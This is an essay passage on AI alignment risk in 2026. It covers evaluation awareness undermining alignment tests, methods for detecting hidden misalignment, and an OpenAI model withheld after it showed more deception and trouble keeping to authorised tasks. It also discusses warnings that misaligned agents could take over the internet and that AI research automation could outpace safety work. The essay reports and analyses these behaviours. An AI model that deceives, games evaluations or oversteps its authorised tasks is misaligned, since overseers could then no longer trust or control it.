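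In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness might be weakening the results of alignment tests. Anthropic acknowledged in August that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. Cotra argues that although companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to score well.

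Researchers can look for hidden faults by deliberately training a model to be misaligned and seeing whether their methods detect it, by trying to read a model's internal workings, and by monitoring what it does in ordinary use. Independent researchers exposed Volkswagen through this kind of monitoring, by measuring exhaust on the road. But these methods have not yet produced much confidence. Anthropic concludes from its experience with training designed to produce misaligned models that serious undetected misalignment is only "somewhat unlikely" in its current models, which is less assurance than an airline would accept about hidden cracks in a wing.

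### Why the risk was low in 2026

AI researchers have regarded alignment as a hard problem for years. In the late 2023 survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 57% of those asked called it harder or much harder than other problems in the field, and 54% thought it was at least very important. Most did not think that working on it at the time was more valuable than working on other problems. They were responding to a short description of alignment, and some may have known little else about it, as was the case for many of the experts in Field's more recent survey.

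By 2026, assessments of the danger relied heavily on what AI could not yet do. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI could not yet escape human control because its abilities were too limited. Anthropic became less confident over the following months. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also revised its assessment of one kind of chemical and biological risk, which concerns misuse rather than alignment, after discovering that a safety filter had had a gap for eleven months.

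METR then checked Anthropic's reasoning on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

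The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to stop the review's publication or remove parts of it, but removed nothing. This makes the criticism more credible but doesn't make up for the limited evidence METR saw.

These findings support calm about the models of mid-2026, but the reason is the models' limited capabilities, not the past success of safety work. A tiger cub is fairly safe to keep in a flat because it is small, not because it has been trained, so its owner has no grounds to expect the adult to be safe. The safety of current models is similarly no grounds to expect more capable ones to be safe.

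OpenAI's decision not to release a model is better evidence that companies can act on a danger in time. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

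The tests found a fault, the company gave up a release because of it, and a replacement followed within weeks, which gives optimists some support. But one of the world's leading AI companies had still trained a model that failed the company's own standards, which suggests that alignment does not improve steadily with each version. The episode also doesn't show how many faults the tests missed, and only the company had a say in whether to release the model.

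### Whether safety work can keep up

If the risk is low because AI's abilities are limited, it will stay low only while they remain limited. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would not be an AI catastrophe in itself, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing after that.

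METR's reviews during 2026 also show growing uncertainty about AI that does AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

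The best reply is that AI can also speed up safety research. If AI systems could do a year's worth of alignment research in a month, safety work might catch up. No team of human chemists could have sped up research on leaded petrol that much. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

Whether this helps depends on which kind of research gains more. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, and the result may soon change.

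The results of much capability research are easy to check. For example, a program can automatically score a model's answers to coding problems. Much safety research is harder to check, because researchers have no automatic way to measure whether a model would stay under control after becoming much more powerful. AI may therefore speed up capability research more than safety research, at least until researchers find safety questions whose answers are as easy to check. Using a model to help test whether models like it can be trusted is also circular. Researchers can reduce this problem by having people or other systems check the model's work, but checking takes time, which was already short.

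People can also gain time by slowing AI development. Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree to limit the pace of development, and that the United States seek similar agreements with China. In November he outlined American legislation that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This would be a political remedy, like the ones that finally removed lead and asbestos, but it would have to come before the harm.

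### Competition between companies

A company that delays a model to test it risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. Amodei himself warns that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" on safety. Competition also gives AI companies a reason to increase the abilities that create the risk. The makers of leaded petrol had a similar reason to play down its dangers, but the additive did not become more dangerous each year as they competed.

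Critics see these pressures at work in Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. Calvin says that Anthropic has signed deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, spends heavily on speeding up its AI research, and has dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei accepts that the company has made some mistakes but defends dropping the promise as a matter of flexibility. The change should worry anyone who expects companies to hold back a dangerous model, because the old promise covered that situation.

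Amodei's answer to competition is a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on other companies. He says he asks new employees who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He also lists decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as delaying a model and adding strict safeguards against biological weapons.

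These are real mechanisms, though he has an obvious interest in believing that his company makes AI safer by staying in the lead. They should work best for practices that are cheap or that customers notice. It is less clear that a rival would copy a long delay. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records fell behind, but car crashes are visible and the victims can sue. A hidden fault in a model's goals may not cost its developer anything until it is too late to prevent harm.

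Competition also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data but removed from the published version most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out details that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern because publishing them could make the race worse. But scientists elsewhere then can't check the conclusion, and much of people's confidence in science comes from such checking.

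Governments can change these incentives by imposing the same rules on every company, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. The question is again whether they can act in time. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article on the news site Transformer, criticised Amodei's earlier proposal to start with transparency laws and add stricter ones as evidence accumulated. It called this approach dangerously naive for someone who expected powerful AI within one or two years. Amodei's later proposals for speed limits and compulsory testing partly answer the criticism, but they have yet to become law. Only the fastest of the responses to the six famous dangers would be quick enough on his timetable.

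### Relying on people who do not assume success

The people who brought earlier dangers under control did not assume that somebody would. Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs before anyone had measured the damage. Berg postponed his own experiment. Programmers spent the late 1990s correcting dates because they expected computers to fail otherwise. If all of them had assumed that technology usually turns out well, they would have had less reason to act, and the record that makes people optimistic would be worse.

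This doesn't make the argument from past success self-defeating, because a forecast can take effort into account. A doctor may predict that a patient will recover because the hospital will treat the infection, and the prediction is sound as long as the staff don't take it as a reason to stop treatment. Someone with no influence over AI could likewise expect it to be made safe because they expect researchers, regulators and campaigners to stay worried.

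The argument becomes risky when the people whose work it depends on accept it. Company directors who assume a fix will arrive may approve a release they would otherwise delay. Voters who assume the same may not press for regulation, and governments seldom impose costly rules without public pressure.
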